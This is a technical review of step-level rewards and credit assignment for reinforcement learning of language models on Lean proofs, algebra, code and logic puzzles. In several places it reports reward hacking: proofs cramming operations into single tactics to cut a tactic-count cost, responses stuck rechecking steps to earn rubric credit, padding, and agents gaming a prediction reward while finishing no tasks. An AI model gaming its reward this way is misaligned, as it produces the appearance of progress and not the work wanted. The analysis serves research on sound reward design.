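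Reaper-1 learns to predict the remaining cost of a goal, and the search favours goals with a low predicted cost. The cost doesn't enter a policy gradient. When the search finds a proof that passes Lean's final check, the model trains to imitate the proof's tactics, so failed searches contribute no penalties. Late in training, the system kept at most two proofs per theorem, those with the lowest estimated cost.

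The model learned to write proofs with fewer tactics, but partly by putting more into each one. The first row of the table covers all 244 problems, and the other rows cover only the 151 that the model solved at all three stages.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After four stages | After the fifth stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, pass@32 | 62.3% | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| Average tactics per proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
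| Median characters per tactic | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Tactics that chain others with `<;>` | 2.9% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Median time to run a tactic | 12 ms | 15 ms | 43 ms |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives an estimate of proof length, though a crude one, since one row is an average and the other a median. It falls from about 410 characters to 260 during the first four stages, then rises to 340 in the fifth, while the number of tactics halves. So the proofs seem to get shorter at first, but the later reduction in tactics seems to come mostly from packing more into each one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model increasingly exploits Lean constructs that combine several operations into one action, and they suggest including running time or text length in the cost.

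When a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, Wang and colleagues count only the penalty for the hardest part. *NanoProof* does much the same by penalizing the depth of the proof. If the split leaves two parts that need three more tactics each, the proof has seven tactics but a penalty of four. This penalizes splitting less than adding the parts' penalties would, which helps because a sensible split often makes a proof easier to find. But a model could also reduce the depth by combining several operations into one tactic.

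### Scoring subgoals

Subgoals are larger units than tactics and can be easier to judge. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to prove that programs meet their specifications. The model proposes lemmas, then proves them one by one. Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem.

As with the tactic `exfalso`, this check can succeed even when the remaining goals cannot be proved, because a false lemma implies anything. A second tool tests each lemma on random inputs and rejects the whole proposal if it finds a counterexample. In 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark, at least one lemma failed this test.

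Proposals that pass both checks get a score for how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem:

$$S = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\bar d(L_1,\dots,L_k)}{d(G)}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of logical and programming operators in a statement, $G$ is the theorem, and $\bar d$ is a smooth version of the maximum of $d$ over the lemmas $L_1,\dots,L_k$. In the paper's example, a theorem with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. Since the larger lemma has 8, the score is about 1 − 8/18 = 0.56.

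The score only counts operators, but it ranked a problem the system later proved as easier than one the system didn't prove about 90% of the time.

GRPO uses this score as the reward for proposing lemmas. The proofs of the lemmas get no such reward, because when a continuous score was combined with a pass-or-fail one, the continuous score dominated and the model stopped improving at proving. The model instead learns to prove lemmas by imitating proofs that Lean has accepted.

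On Verina, a benchmark of 189 programs, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 26.9% to 29.1% at pass@1 and from 66.1% to 68.8% at pass@32. The pass@32 gain is about five programs and comes from a single training run. Splitting the problem into lemmas had a much larger effect, raising an existing model's score from 20.1% to 44.9% without any training. No experiment compared the finer score with a pass-or-fail reward for the lemmas, so the benefit of the finer score is unknown.

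Two other projects reward partial progress on proofs about hardware and software. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026) covers chip designs, whose proofs often need auxiliary facts called helper assertions. It scores the remaining work from 1 (no helpers) to 0 (complete proof). Of three candidate measures, the distance to a known proof best separated successful attempts from unsuccessful ones. Like the trace comparison for Python, this measure requires a known correct solution. The reward also penalizes false helpers, and training keeps only high-reward attempts.

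*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and gives partial credit to programs that build but don't verify. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Some of that reward went to programs that failed verification, so the average isn't a success rate. A model could also learn to collect partial credit without proving more.

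A failed proof attempt may contain a complete proof of something else. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) uses such proofs in a logical system with three axiom schemes and one rule of inference. Whenever an attempt arrives at a single formula, the steps up to that point prove that formula, even if it wasn't the target. The formula becomes a new goal for later attempts, and the steps become training data.

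This gives some steps of a failed attempt positive credit, which Kim and Yun's scores never do. Something similar might work in Lean, where proofs often establish intermediate facts with the `have` tactic, and Lean can check each of those proofs separately. But many of the facts would be as trivial as 0 ≤ 1 + 2x, so a training method would still need a way to tell which were worth proving.

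## Checking single equations in informal mathematics

A Lean tactic acts on a recorded list of hypotheses and goals, so there is no doubt about what it may assume. An equation in an ordinary written solution has no such list. Suppose the task is to solve x² = 4x, and a model writes:

1. x² = 4x
2. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 4.
3. So the only solution is 4.

The equation x² = 4x also has the solution 0, which line 2 loses by dividing by x, which isn't allowed when x is 0. A checker that substitutes 4 into the original equation gets 16 = 16 and accepts the line. Substitution confirms that 4 is a solution, but it doesn't test the mistaken inference from x² = 4x to x = 4.

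Substitution catches false solutions introduced by an algebraic step. For example, squaring both sides of √x = x − 2 leads to x² − 5x + 4 = 0, which has the solutions 1 and 4. Only 4 solves the original equation, because substituting 1 gives 1 = −1.

Whether line 2 is wrong also depends on the problem's wording. If the problem said that x was the side length of a square, x would be positive and dividing by it would be valid. Skipped steps also make checking harder. "x² = 4x, so x = 0 or x = 4" is correct but leaves out the factoring, so a checker has to supply it. When a correct step leaves out more, the checker may fail to verify it.

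Finally, a true equation can still be out of place in a solution. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a mathematically true step can be unusable for the current goal in Lean. Lean will usually reject such a step, but nothing stops a model from writing it in prose and continuing.

### Computer algebra

A computer algebra system such as SymPy, a Python library, can test an equation by subtracting one side from the other and simplifying. For (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, the difference simplifies to 0, so the equation holds for every x. The same test rejects x² = 4x, although it is a valid condition on x. A checker therefore must classify each line as an identity, a condition, or a definition such as "let y = x − 2".

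If the difference simplifies to 0, the two sides agree wherever both are defined. SymPy turns x²/x into x without recording that x can't be 0, so it would miss the problem with line 2. If the difference doesn't simplify to 0, the equation may be false, or SymPy may have failed to simplify the difference. Trying a few numbers can settle this, because an identity is false if its sides differ at any permitted value. But the checker needs a list or range of permitted values, because √(x²) = x holds for every positive number and fails for every negative one.

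SymPy also has to read the equation correctly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives cases in which SymPy failed to match equivalent final answers. In one, the symbols *i* and *n* appeared in a different order, and *i* was written with a different typesetting command. In another, the two formulas used different letters for the index of a product. A step checker would encounter the same notation, and it should return "unknown" in such cases, because failing to read an equation is not evidence that it is false.

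O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, avoids reading prose altogether. A small network, which is not a language model, chooses operations such as "subtract b", and SymPy applies them to both sides. The reward for each operation is the fall in the equation's complexity:

$$R = C(\text{before}) - C(\text{after})$$

Here $C$ counts the nodes and edges in the trees that represent the expressions. The equation x² = 4x has complexity 10 and x = 4 has complexity 2, so dividing by x would earn a reward of +8. Subtracting 4x instead keeps both solutions, but the result, x² − 4x = 0, has complexity 14, so this step earns −4. Later steps can make up the difference, since the rewards add up to the total fall in complexity, but the reward does not reflect that dividing by x loses the solution x = 0.

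O'Keeffe's solver handles that with a separate rule, which forbids dividing by anything that is zero at one of the equation's solutions. It doesn't check each step for equivalence, and it counts an equation as solved once it finds one solution that passes substitution. For sin x = 0, it accepts x = 0 alone, even though every multiple of π is a solution.

The solver was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward at every step. It reached 93% on a benchmark of linear equations, about the same as the best earlier system, and 50% on a set of more deeply nested equations. However, its network could choose only from a list of legal operations, whereas a language model can write any line, including an illegal one.

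*VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses SymPy to check the training problems instead of the solutions. It trains language models to differentiate functions, starting with easy subproblems. For the derivative of sin(x²), a subproblem is the derivative of x². SymPy checks that the subproblem's answer, 2x, appears in the answer to the larger problem, 2x cos(x²). The subproblem must also be less deeply nested than the larger problem and follow from a rule of calculus.

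When a model proposed the subproblems, 21.6% failed at least one of these conditions. Removing invalid subproblems raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 32% to 68%. Some of the rejected subproblems may have been useful, because the conditions can exclude subproblems that are needed. For example, differentiating x · sin x requires the derivative of sin x, but sin x is as deeply nested as the product, so it fails the strict version of the nesting condition. The gain comes from choosing better practice problems, so it is not evidence about rewarding single equations.

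### Solutions written as programs

A model can also write its solution as a short program with one assignment per line. Suppose a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the problem is to find its original price.

```python
share_paid = 1 - 0.60
original = 14.40 / share_paid
```

When a model writes its solution as lines of Python, Python does the arithmetic, so the model can't miscalculate. Software can run every line and check that each number comes from the problem or an earlier line. A line that doesn't parse is a formatting failure, which is easy to tell apart from a wrong value.

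Running a program checks the calculation but doesn't detect whether the model misread the problem. Suppose an item sells for $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the model writes `original = 14.40 / 0.60` to find the original price. The program runs, both numbers come from the problem, and the result is correctly in dollars. The answer is still wrong because 60% is the discount, not the share of the price the customer paid.

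The format also works poorly for problems with an unknown, because `x = 4` is a valid Python assignment and runs whether or not 4 solves the equation.

Some methods let the model write prose and then convert it into this kind of structure. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) converts each step of a word problem's solution into an expression and joins the expressions into one tree. It then compares only the final value with the known answer, so two mistakes that cancel out would pass.

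*Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about financial reports. Its checker tests the arithmetic, the units, the period and the source of each number without seeing the right answer. With the largest token budgets, the system answered about 44% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% for a single call to the same model. The system also plans its searches and can make several attempts, so the checker may not explain the whole difference. The system uses the checker to accept or reject answers, and the model can use the checker's findings to repair rejected ones, but the checker is not used in training.

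Small reinforcement learning experiments on arithmetic puzzles have used programs with one assignment per line. These experiments add the checks into one score for the whole program, so they don't test whether scoring the lines separately helps.

### Translating each step into Lean

A stricter check is to state each step as a theorem and try to prove it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, do this for finished solutions. GPT-4o translates a step into a Lean statement, and a prover then makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. The result depends heavily on the translation. Here are three ways to translate line 2 of the x² = 4x solution:

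| Hypothesis | Conclusion | Provable? |
|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | x² = 4x | yes |
| x² = 4x | x = 4 | no, since x may be 0 |
| x² = 4x and x ≠ 0 | x = 4 | yes |

The first statement repeats the substitution check. The second catches the mistake, and Safe's approach should produce it because the approach takes the line before a transformation as the hypothesis and the line after it as the conclusion. The third is right only if the problem rules out 0, but a translator might add that condition on its own. An "if and only if" statement is best for solving an equation, and Lean can express that too.

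Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, its translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover found no proof. In a test on 43,652 steps, about 71% became valid Lean statements. The prover proved 81% of these, or 57% of all steps. But GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the statements as poor matches for the original step. If the prover did equally well on good and bad translations, only about 47% of all steps had a proof of roughly the right statement.

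A missing proof is weak evidence of a mistake in the step, because the translation may be wrong or the prover may be too weak. Of the steps with a proof, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps without a proof. This difference is real but far too small to justify treating every unproved step as an error.

Liu and colleagues therefore train a small network to judge a whole solution from its sequence of states, rather than scoring each step separately. They combine the network's score with that of a PRM and use the result to pick the best of five solutions. With Llama 3.1 on 500 competition problems, this gave 60.0% accuracy, against 58.1% for the PRM alone. Combining the PRM with an ordinary whole-answer reward model gave 59.6%, or about two fewer problems solved than with the network that uses Lean checks. The gap was larger for a weaker model,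 DeepSeek-Math, at 52.4% to 50.1%.

Safe needs about four to eight times as many model calls per step as a PRM. Liu and colleagues cite this as an obstacle to reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work.

A proof can also mislead if it proves the wrong statement. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check informal answers without any training, and reports that a judge had to check the translated statement to prevent false certificates. A second judge decides whether a failed attempt needs new mathematics or only a repair to the Lean code.

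### When Lean rejects a sound step

In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each step in prose and Lean at the same time, so it is clear which sentence belongs to which piece of Lean code. The model gets no feedback from Lean while it writes. As in Kim and Yun's work, the first step that fails and every step after it are labelled incorrect. A second model reads the error message, tries to repair purely syntactic mistakes, and sorts the remaining failures by whether the mathematics or the formalization caused them.

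In a test of these labels, Claude Opus 5 judged a sample of proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A second test used steps where Lean had first failed, 30 for each type of failure.

| Type of failure | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|
| Rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 |
| Theorem misapplied | 26 of 30 |
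| Other formalization failure | 26 of 30 |
| Automation couldn't close the goal | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 |

The first four types are failures of formalization and account for about a third of all incorrect proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed them from the training data. The last two types are supposed to be mathematical errors (dividing by x without ruling out 0 would be an unjustified assumption), but the judge still marked 43% of the steps in these types as sound. If the judge is right, a method that penalized these steps would often penalize good mathematics.

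The labels are still useful in bulk. The final collection has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on this data labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, while the same model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues reached 60.3%. That test favours the Lean-based labels because it comes from the same procedure, but the verifier trained on them also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. On the fourth, ProcessBench, which tests for the first error in a solution, it scored 74.9 against 83.0.

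GRPO was used to train the verifier, with a reward for labelling steps correctly. The verifier then helped select proofs, but no model was trained on its scores to write better ones.

### Learning from formal problems

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, avoid the translation problem by starting with solutions that are already formal. Their method, FoVer, labels the steps using Isabelle (a proof assistant like Lean) and Z3 (a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together). To check a step with Z3, FoVer combines the step's premises with the negation of its conclusion. If these can't all be true together, the conclusion follows from the premises.

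Suppose the given facts are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". A response validly derives B from the first two facts, then derives C from B and "A implies B". C follows from the given facts, but not from the premises that the step cites, so FoVer labels the step incorrect.

Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so FoVer runs it once for each step, with all the other steps replaced by placeholders that Isabelle accepts without proof. FoVer, unlike LeanPRM, can therefore correctly label steps that come after an error.

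Every step gets an exact label if the solution is in a valid format. Kamoi and colleagues trained PRMs on 40,000 such steps and applied them to solutions in ordinary prose. On ProcessBench, the chance that the PRM ranked a correct step above an incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The gain was much smaller when the PRMs were used to choose the best of seven answers, with average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rising from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen.

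The PRM's scores for prose are predictions and lack the guarantee that Z3 or Isabelle gave the training labels. They can also be too strict. In one problem, x is a whole number between 4.2 and 5.444…, and the solution rounds the upper limit to 5.44. The rounding is harmless because x is 5 either way, but the trained PRM lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68. In reinforcement learning, this score might teach a model to avoid such rounding. Kamoi and colleagues didn't test this, since they used the PRMs only to find errors and select answers.

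### Exact step checks in reinforcement learning

In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning with exact step checks on logic puzzles. They train models to write each step in words and as a formula for Z3. They reward a step only if it is novel, meaning it follows from the clues but doesn't restate a clue or follow from the earlier steps alone. They penalize contradictions. Rewarding validity alone gives models an incentive to pad their reasoning, which the novelty condition reduces.

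On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, the method beat the best outcome-only reward by up to 15.4 percentage points, and on law-school admission questions by up to 11.4 points. The model also has to translate the clues and can make mistakes, so the software reduces the reward if the translated clues don't have exactly one answer. A wrong translation can still pass this check if it describes a different puzzle with one answer.

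The idea of novelty doesn't apply directly to algebra. The correct conclusion from x² = 4x is "x = 0 or x = 4", which is logically equivalent to the equation. Under Ali and colleagues' definition, it would count as a restatement of a premise and receive no reward. A good step in solving an equation often keeps the same information but puts it in a more useful form.

Two related methods also work with logic. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) has the model declare which earlier statements each conclusion depends on, and later steps can use the conclusion only if a solver confirms that it follows. This approach would address the missing assumptions in ordinary prose if models could be made to list them. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) rewards structured steps that a prover can verify, and leaves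 general natural-language reasoning to future work.

Safe and FoVer select answers, LeanPRM trains a verifier, and the solver-based rewards are for logic. None of them uses an exact verdict on each equation to train a language model to write ordinary algebra, so the evidence most relevant to this question is missing.

### Judges with a rubric

Where no exact check exists, another language model can judge the steps. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use such judgments to train models to solve maths problems. They first measured how often a single reward for a whole response is wrong for its individual steps. Across about 1,000 responses, 18.2% of the steps in those with a correct answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in those with a wrong answer were correct. Half of the 388 responses with a correct answer contained at least one wrong step.

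Their judge works from a rubric, a list of things to look for in solutions to one problem. GPT-5 writes the rubric after comparing correct and flawed solutions, so the method needs problems with known answers. Some items describe good standard steps, some describe typical mistakes, and some give a bonus for things like a useful cross-check. For x² = 4x, a typical mistake might be "divides by x without considering 0". The judge decides which items apply and identifies the step for each. The resulting reward or penalty is added to the usual reward for the final answer, but only for that step's tokens.

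This works on any prose the judge can read, and it doesn't require a translation that could fail. But there is no clear way to tell whether a step is false or the judge misunderstood it. The judge can also identify a real mistake but attach it to the wrong step. A step that no rubric item mentions gets no step reward, even if it contains an error that GPT-5 didn't anticipate.

The method raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 3.57 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 2.75 points for one with 32 billion, compared with using a rubric to score whole responses. On the 2025 AIME, the share of responses with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Some of the improvement may come from another change, since Xie and colleagues also normalize the rubric score separately from the outcome reward.

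They introduced that separation because models had learned to exploit the whole-response rubric. It rewarded visible effort such as checking one's work, and 48.1% of responses on the AIME got stuck rewriting and rechecking the same steps, often without finishing. With step-level rewards, that share fell to 26.5%.

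## Why an estimator that scores whole responses loses step information

GRPO and RLOO assign the same number to every token of a response, so they can't weight one line differently from the rest, even when a checker has found the error in that line. If one line of a program gets a step reward of +1 and another gets −1, the total is 0, and the program gets the same update as one with no step rewards.

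Singh and colleagues describe this limit in terms of the updates an estimator can make. Given eight responses to a prompt, a whole-response estimator assigns one weight to each. Its update is a weighted sum of eight directions, each of which makes one entire response more likely. In general, no set of weights makes line 2 of a program more likely and line 3 less likely.

Step rewards can produce such updates, but so can noise. Singh and colleagues tried three step rewards, and most of each update was of a kind that no weighting of whole responses could produce. They compared that part with a separate estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. For a reward based on sampled continuations, the cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they shuffled the same scores among the steps of each response, it was −0.01. (A good direction wasn't enough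 in that experiment, since training with this reward did no better than outcome-only GRPO after the same number of updates.)

### Rewards that have already arrived

Suppose a reward can arrive at any token, and call the reward at the $k$-th token $r_k$. The policy gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(\sum_k r_k\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

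This formula weights each token by all the rewards, including those that arrived before it. A token can't affect earlier rewards, so on average they make no difference.

For example, suppose the model has two possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a parameter sets the log-odds of the first. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to that parameter is 0.3 for the first token and −0.7 for the second, so the average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0. If the program already has a reward of 5, both derivatives are multiplied by 5 and the average is still 0. The same holds for any number of possible next tokens.

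In a single sample, however, the earlier rewards don't cancel. If line 1 earns a reward of 1, every later token gets an extra weight of 1, including the tokens of a bug on line 12. Dropping the earlier rewards removes this noise and leaves the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from a given token onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$$

A baseline $b$ that depends only on the prefix cancels on average for the same reason, so the estimator can subtract it from the reward-to-go:

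$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(x, y_{<t})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The baseline can predict the reward poorly without changing the average gradient. But it can't depend on the token whose weight it adjusts, or on anything after that token. For example, a baseline equal to the reward-to-go would make every weight 0.

GRPO's group mean breaks this rule slightly, because it includes the response's own reward. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, before any division by the standard deviation. With four responses, the expected update is a quarter too small but points in the right direction.

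An estimator that scores whole responses loses information when there are step rewards or when something is known about the value of each prefix. If the only reward is for the outcome, the estimator loses nothing on average, because the reward arrives after the last token and the reward-to-go is the same at every token.

### A step reward that cancels out

Potential-based shaping is the best-known way to add step rewards without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the best policy stays the same if the added reward equals the change in some score of the state, called the potential. Any other added reward may change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

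A well-known failure shows why the reward should be a change in potential. An agent riding a simulated bicycle got a bonus for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. If the bonus were a change in potential, riding away would subtract as much reward as riding back added, so a full loop would add nothing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give this as the intuition behind the theorem.

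In text generation the state is the prefix. The general theorem includes a discount on later rewards, but Lambert notes that training for language models usually leaves it out. The added reward for step $t$ is then

$$F_t = \Phi(\text{prefix}_t) - \Phi(\text{prefix}_{t-1})$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential. A response can't loop back to an earlier prefix, because every token makes it longer. In fact, any step reward that depends only on the text so far is a change in potential, since $\Phi$ can simply be the total earned up to that point. The requirement that matters is at the end: every finished response must have the same potential, normally 0. The intermediate terms then cancel, and the step rewards add up to

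$$\sum_t F_t = 0 - \Phi(x) = -\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the potential of the prompt alone.

The median function's prefixes had values of 0.8 at the start, 0.9 after line 2, 0.3 after line 3 (`m = s[n//2]`) and 0 after line 4 (`return m`). With these values as the potential, the step rewards are the progress scores from earlier, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.3, which add up to −0.8. A better program might average the two middle elements on line 3 and have a value of 0.99 after that line. Its step rewards are +0.1, +0.09 and −0.99, which also add up to −0.8. (The −0.99 looks harsh, but it comes with the outcome reward of 1, so the last line nets +0.01.)

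GRPO adds up the rewards of each response and subtracts the group mean. Here the step rewards lower every response's total by 0.8, so the mean also falls by 0.8. The standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage is the same as it was without the step rewards. If every program fails, the advantages are all still 0, even if the potential is perfectly accurate.

An estimator based on reward-to-go doesn't cancel them in this way. The step rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(\text{prefix}_{t-1})$, so a response with outcome $R$ gets

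$$G_t = R - \Phi(\text{prefix}_{t-1})$$

This is the outcome minus a baseline that depends only on the prefix. Shaping therefore changes the noise in the update but not the update's average. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on training robots, proves the corresponding result with discounting. Shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

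The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a critic's predictions change during training. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

### Three ways to weight the same program

Suppose the estimator has the true values of the median function's prefixes. The program fails, so its outcome is 0. We can weight its lines in three natural ways.

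| Estimator | Lines 1 and 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus the value of the prompt | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Reward-to-go minus the value before the step | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Value after the step minus the value before it | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

For the last line, the value after the step is the outcome, 0.

All three estimators have the correct average gradient, but only the one-step differences in the bottom row give the first two lines a positive weight. In the middle row, line 3 gets −0.9 because this particular program failed. After that line, 30% of programs recover, and in those the line gets 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. Its average weight is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × (−0.9) = −0.6, the same as the one-step difference. The one-step difference is the middle row's weight averaged over every way of finishing the program.

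The whole-response estimator gives line 3 a weight of +0.2 when the program recovers and −0.8 when it fails, for an average of −0.5. This is 0.1 higher than −0.6, but the estimator would add the same 0.1 to any other line 3 the model might have written, so the difference cancels. For both estimators that use the actual outcome, the weight on line 3 has a standard deviation of 0.46 across programs, compared with zero for one-step differences.

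### When the values are wrong

One-step differences remove this noise by relying on the values, which in practice come from a critic or from sampled completions. Suppose a critic predicts a 0.7 chance of recovering after line 3 instead of 0.3. Line 3 then gets 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, a third of the right penalty, and line 4 gets −0.7. Sampling more programs doesn't help, because the critic makes the same error every time. If it predicted 0.95, line 3 would get +0.05, and training would reinforce the bug.

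Reward-to-go minus the value doesn't have this problem. Its weight for line 3 depends on the prediction before the line, which is still 0.9, so the average weight is still −0.6. The wrong prediction affects line 4, but it lowers the weights of `return m` and of a successful repair by the same 0.4. The average update therefore stays correct, although a bad critic makes individual updates noisier.

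Lambert puts the general case this way: the true advantage gives the lowest possible variance, if one can compute it accurately. When the values are rough, it can be better to mix the two estimators. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual method with PPO, does this by adding a share of the later differences to each one:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the one-step difference, including any reward that arrives at that step. The formula gives the bottom row of the table when $\lambda = 0$ and the middle row when $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights for the median function are about −0.28, −0.75 and −0.3. Increasing $\lambda$ adds noise but reduces dependence on the critic.

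### A new goal or better credit

In these examples, step information helps divide the credit for the outcome, and a correct program remains the only goal. Training can also treat step scores as separate rewards. It then optimizes the model for both the step scores and the outcome, and the model may improve on one by doing worse on the other.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or delay their end. Dai and colleagues saw padding that fits this pattern when they rewarded every good line of code.

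Even a change in potential becomes a new goal if the final potential isn't fixed. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, train agents on long computer tasks, such as building a clean database from messy sales records. After every turn, their software compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate states and gives a potential between 0 and 1. The reward for the turn is 0.25 times the change in potential. The starting potential is 0, and Hu and colleagues keep the final one, so the total is

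$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(\text{final files})$$

They acknowledge that this changes the objective. It also gives GRPO a training signal when every attempt fails. But the total depends only on the final files. Two attempts that reach the same files by different routes get the same reward, so the reward doesn't identify which turns were good. The scores after each turn add up to a single graded outcome reward, much like the share of tests passed.

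Any attempt that passes still earns more than any attempt that fails, but a worse policy can earn more on average under the new goal. An agent that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125, while one that never passes but always reaches a potential of 0.9 averages 0.225.

Lowering the 0.25 factor would reduce this risk under RLOO, but not in GRPO groups where every attempt fails. Suppose four failed attempts end with potentials of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −0.58 for the first three and 1.73 for the fourth. A group with one real success and three failures would get the same advantages, and lowering the factor to 0.01 would not change them.

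In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents to predict what they would observe next and rewarded each change in the accuracy of the prediction, multiplied by 0.1. All eleven runs that kept both this reward and GRPO's usual division collapsed. In a text game about household tasks, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Lowering the factor to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, but removing only the division restored task success to the level of training without the reward.

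That experiment differs from the example above in two ways. GRPO compared individual steps rather than whole attempts, so the rewards didn't cancel within an attempt. The potential scored the agent's own predictions instead of the state of the game, so the guarantee from Ng and colleagues didn't apply.

### Ignoring or penalizing what follows an error

Many schemes that use a first error give some tokens zero weight or penalize others more. One can check whether such a scheme changes the average gradient by comparing all the steps the model might write after a fixed prefix. Each step's weight is averaged over all the ways the response could continue, and the differences between these averages should equal the differences between the steps' chances of success. Any amount the scheme adds equally to all the steps cancels, as a baseline does.

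After an unrecoverable error, every continuation fails, so all the differences should be 0, and giving every later token a weight of 0 is exact. GRPO's −0.58 on every token of a failed response is also correct on average, but it adds noise. Ignoring the tokens after the error removes this noise without adding bias, provided the error is unrecoverable, which a failed Lean tactic usually is.

Penalizing those tokens is inexact. In the earlier example of Kim and Yun's scores, the first token of every tactic after the error gets −0.93, while a token that ends the proof gets −0.58. The proof fails either way, so the weights should be equal, but the gap of 0.35 favors stopping early. This might be harmless after an error, but the model doesn't have Lean's result while it writes, so it could also learn to cut off sound proofs. Kim and Yun report that the average proof length stayed stable under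 all their training methods, so there is no sign that this happened.

Their own idealized account supports ignoring these tactics. In it, the value of a proof rises along an error-free prefix, drops to 0 at the first error and stays there, so the ideal step signal after the error is 0. (The account also assumes that a tactic without an error never lowers the value, but a valid tactic can lead to a dead end.)

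Recoverable errors are different. After line 3 of the median function, the model repairs the program 30% of the time and writes `return m` the rest of the time. With reward-to-go minus the value, the repair should get +0.7 and `return m` should get −0.3. A scheme that blames line 3 and gives line 4 no weight in programs that fail still gives the repair +0.7, but it gives `return m` 0.

By the same calculation as for the two tokens, the correct average push towards the repair is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.21. Without the second term it is 0.147, so the model learns to repair the mistake 30% more slowly. If the scheme also ignored line 4 in programs that succeed, the model wouldn't learn to repair the mistake at all.

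The trace comparison of Kumar and colleagues assigns all the blame for a failed program to the block where its variables first go wrong. In Python, later code can still correct most such faults before the function returns, so the method is biased even when it identifies the right block. The bias mostly weakens the training signal on the other lines rather than reversing it, much as plain REINFORCE can learn while ignoring failed programs. It may be worth accepting in return for less noise.

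### Scores that depend on the outcome

Kim and Yun's scheme gives `intro x` a score of 1 if the proof succeeds and −0.05 if a later tactic fails, although the prefix is the same in both cases. A potential must give each prefix a single value, so the guarantee from Ng and colleagues doesn't cover these scores.

Kim and Yun show that the scores of any one proof can be written as changes in a potential, by setting the potential to 0 at the end of the proof and working backwards. But this gives a different potential for each proof. The starting potential is −3 for the successful three-tactic proof from earlier and +0.3 for the version with the faulty `omega`, even though both proofs start from the same theorem. Kim and Yun present this construction as a way to interpret their scores and claim no formal guarantee.

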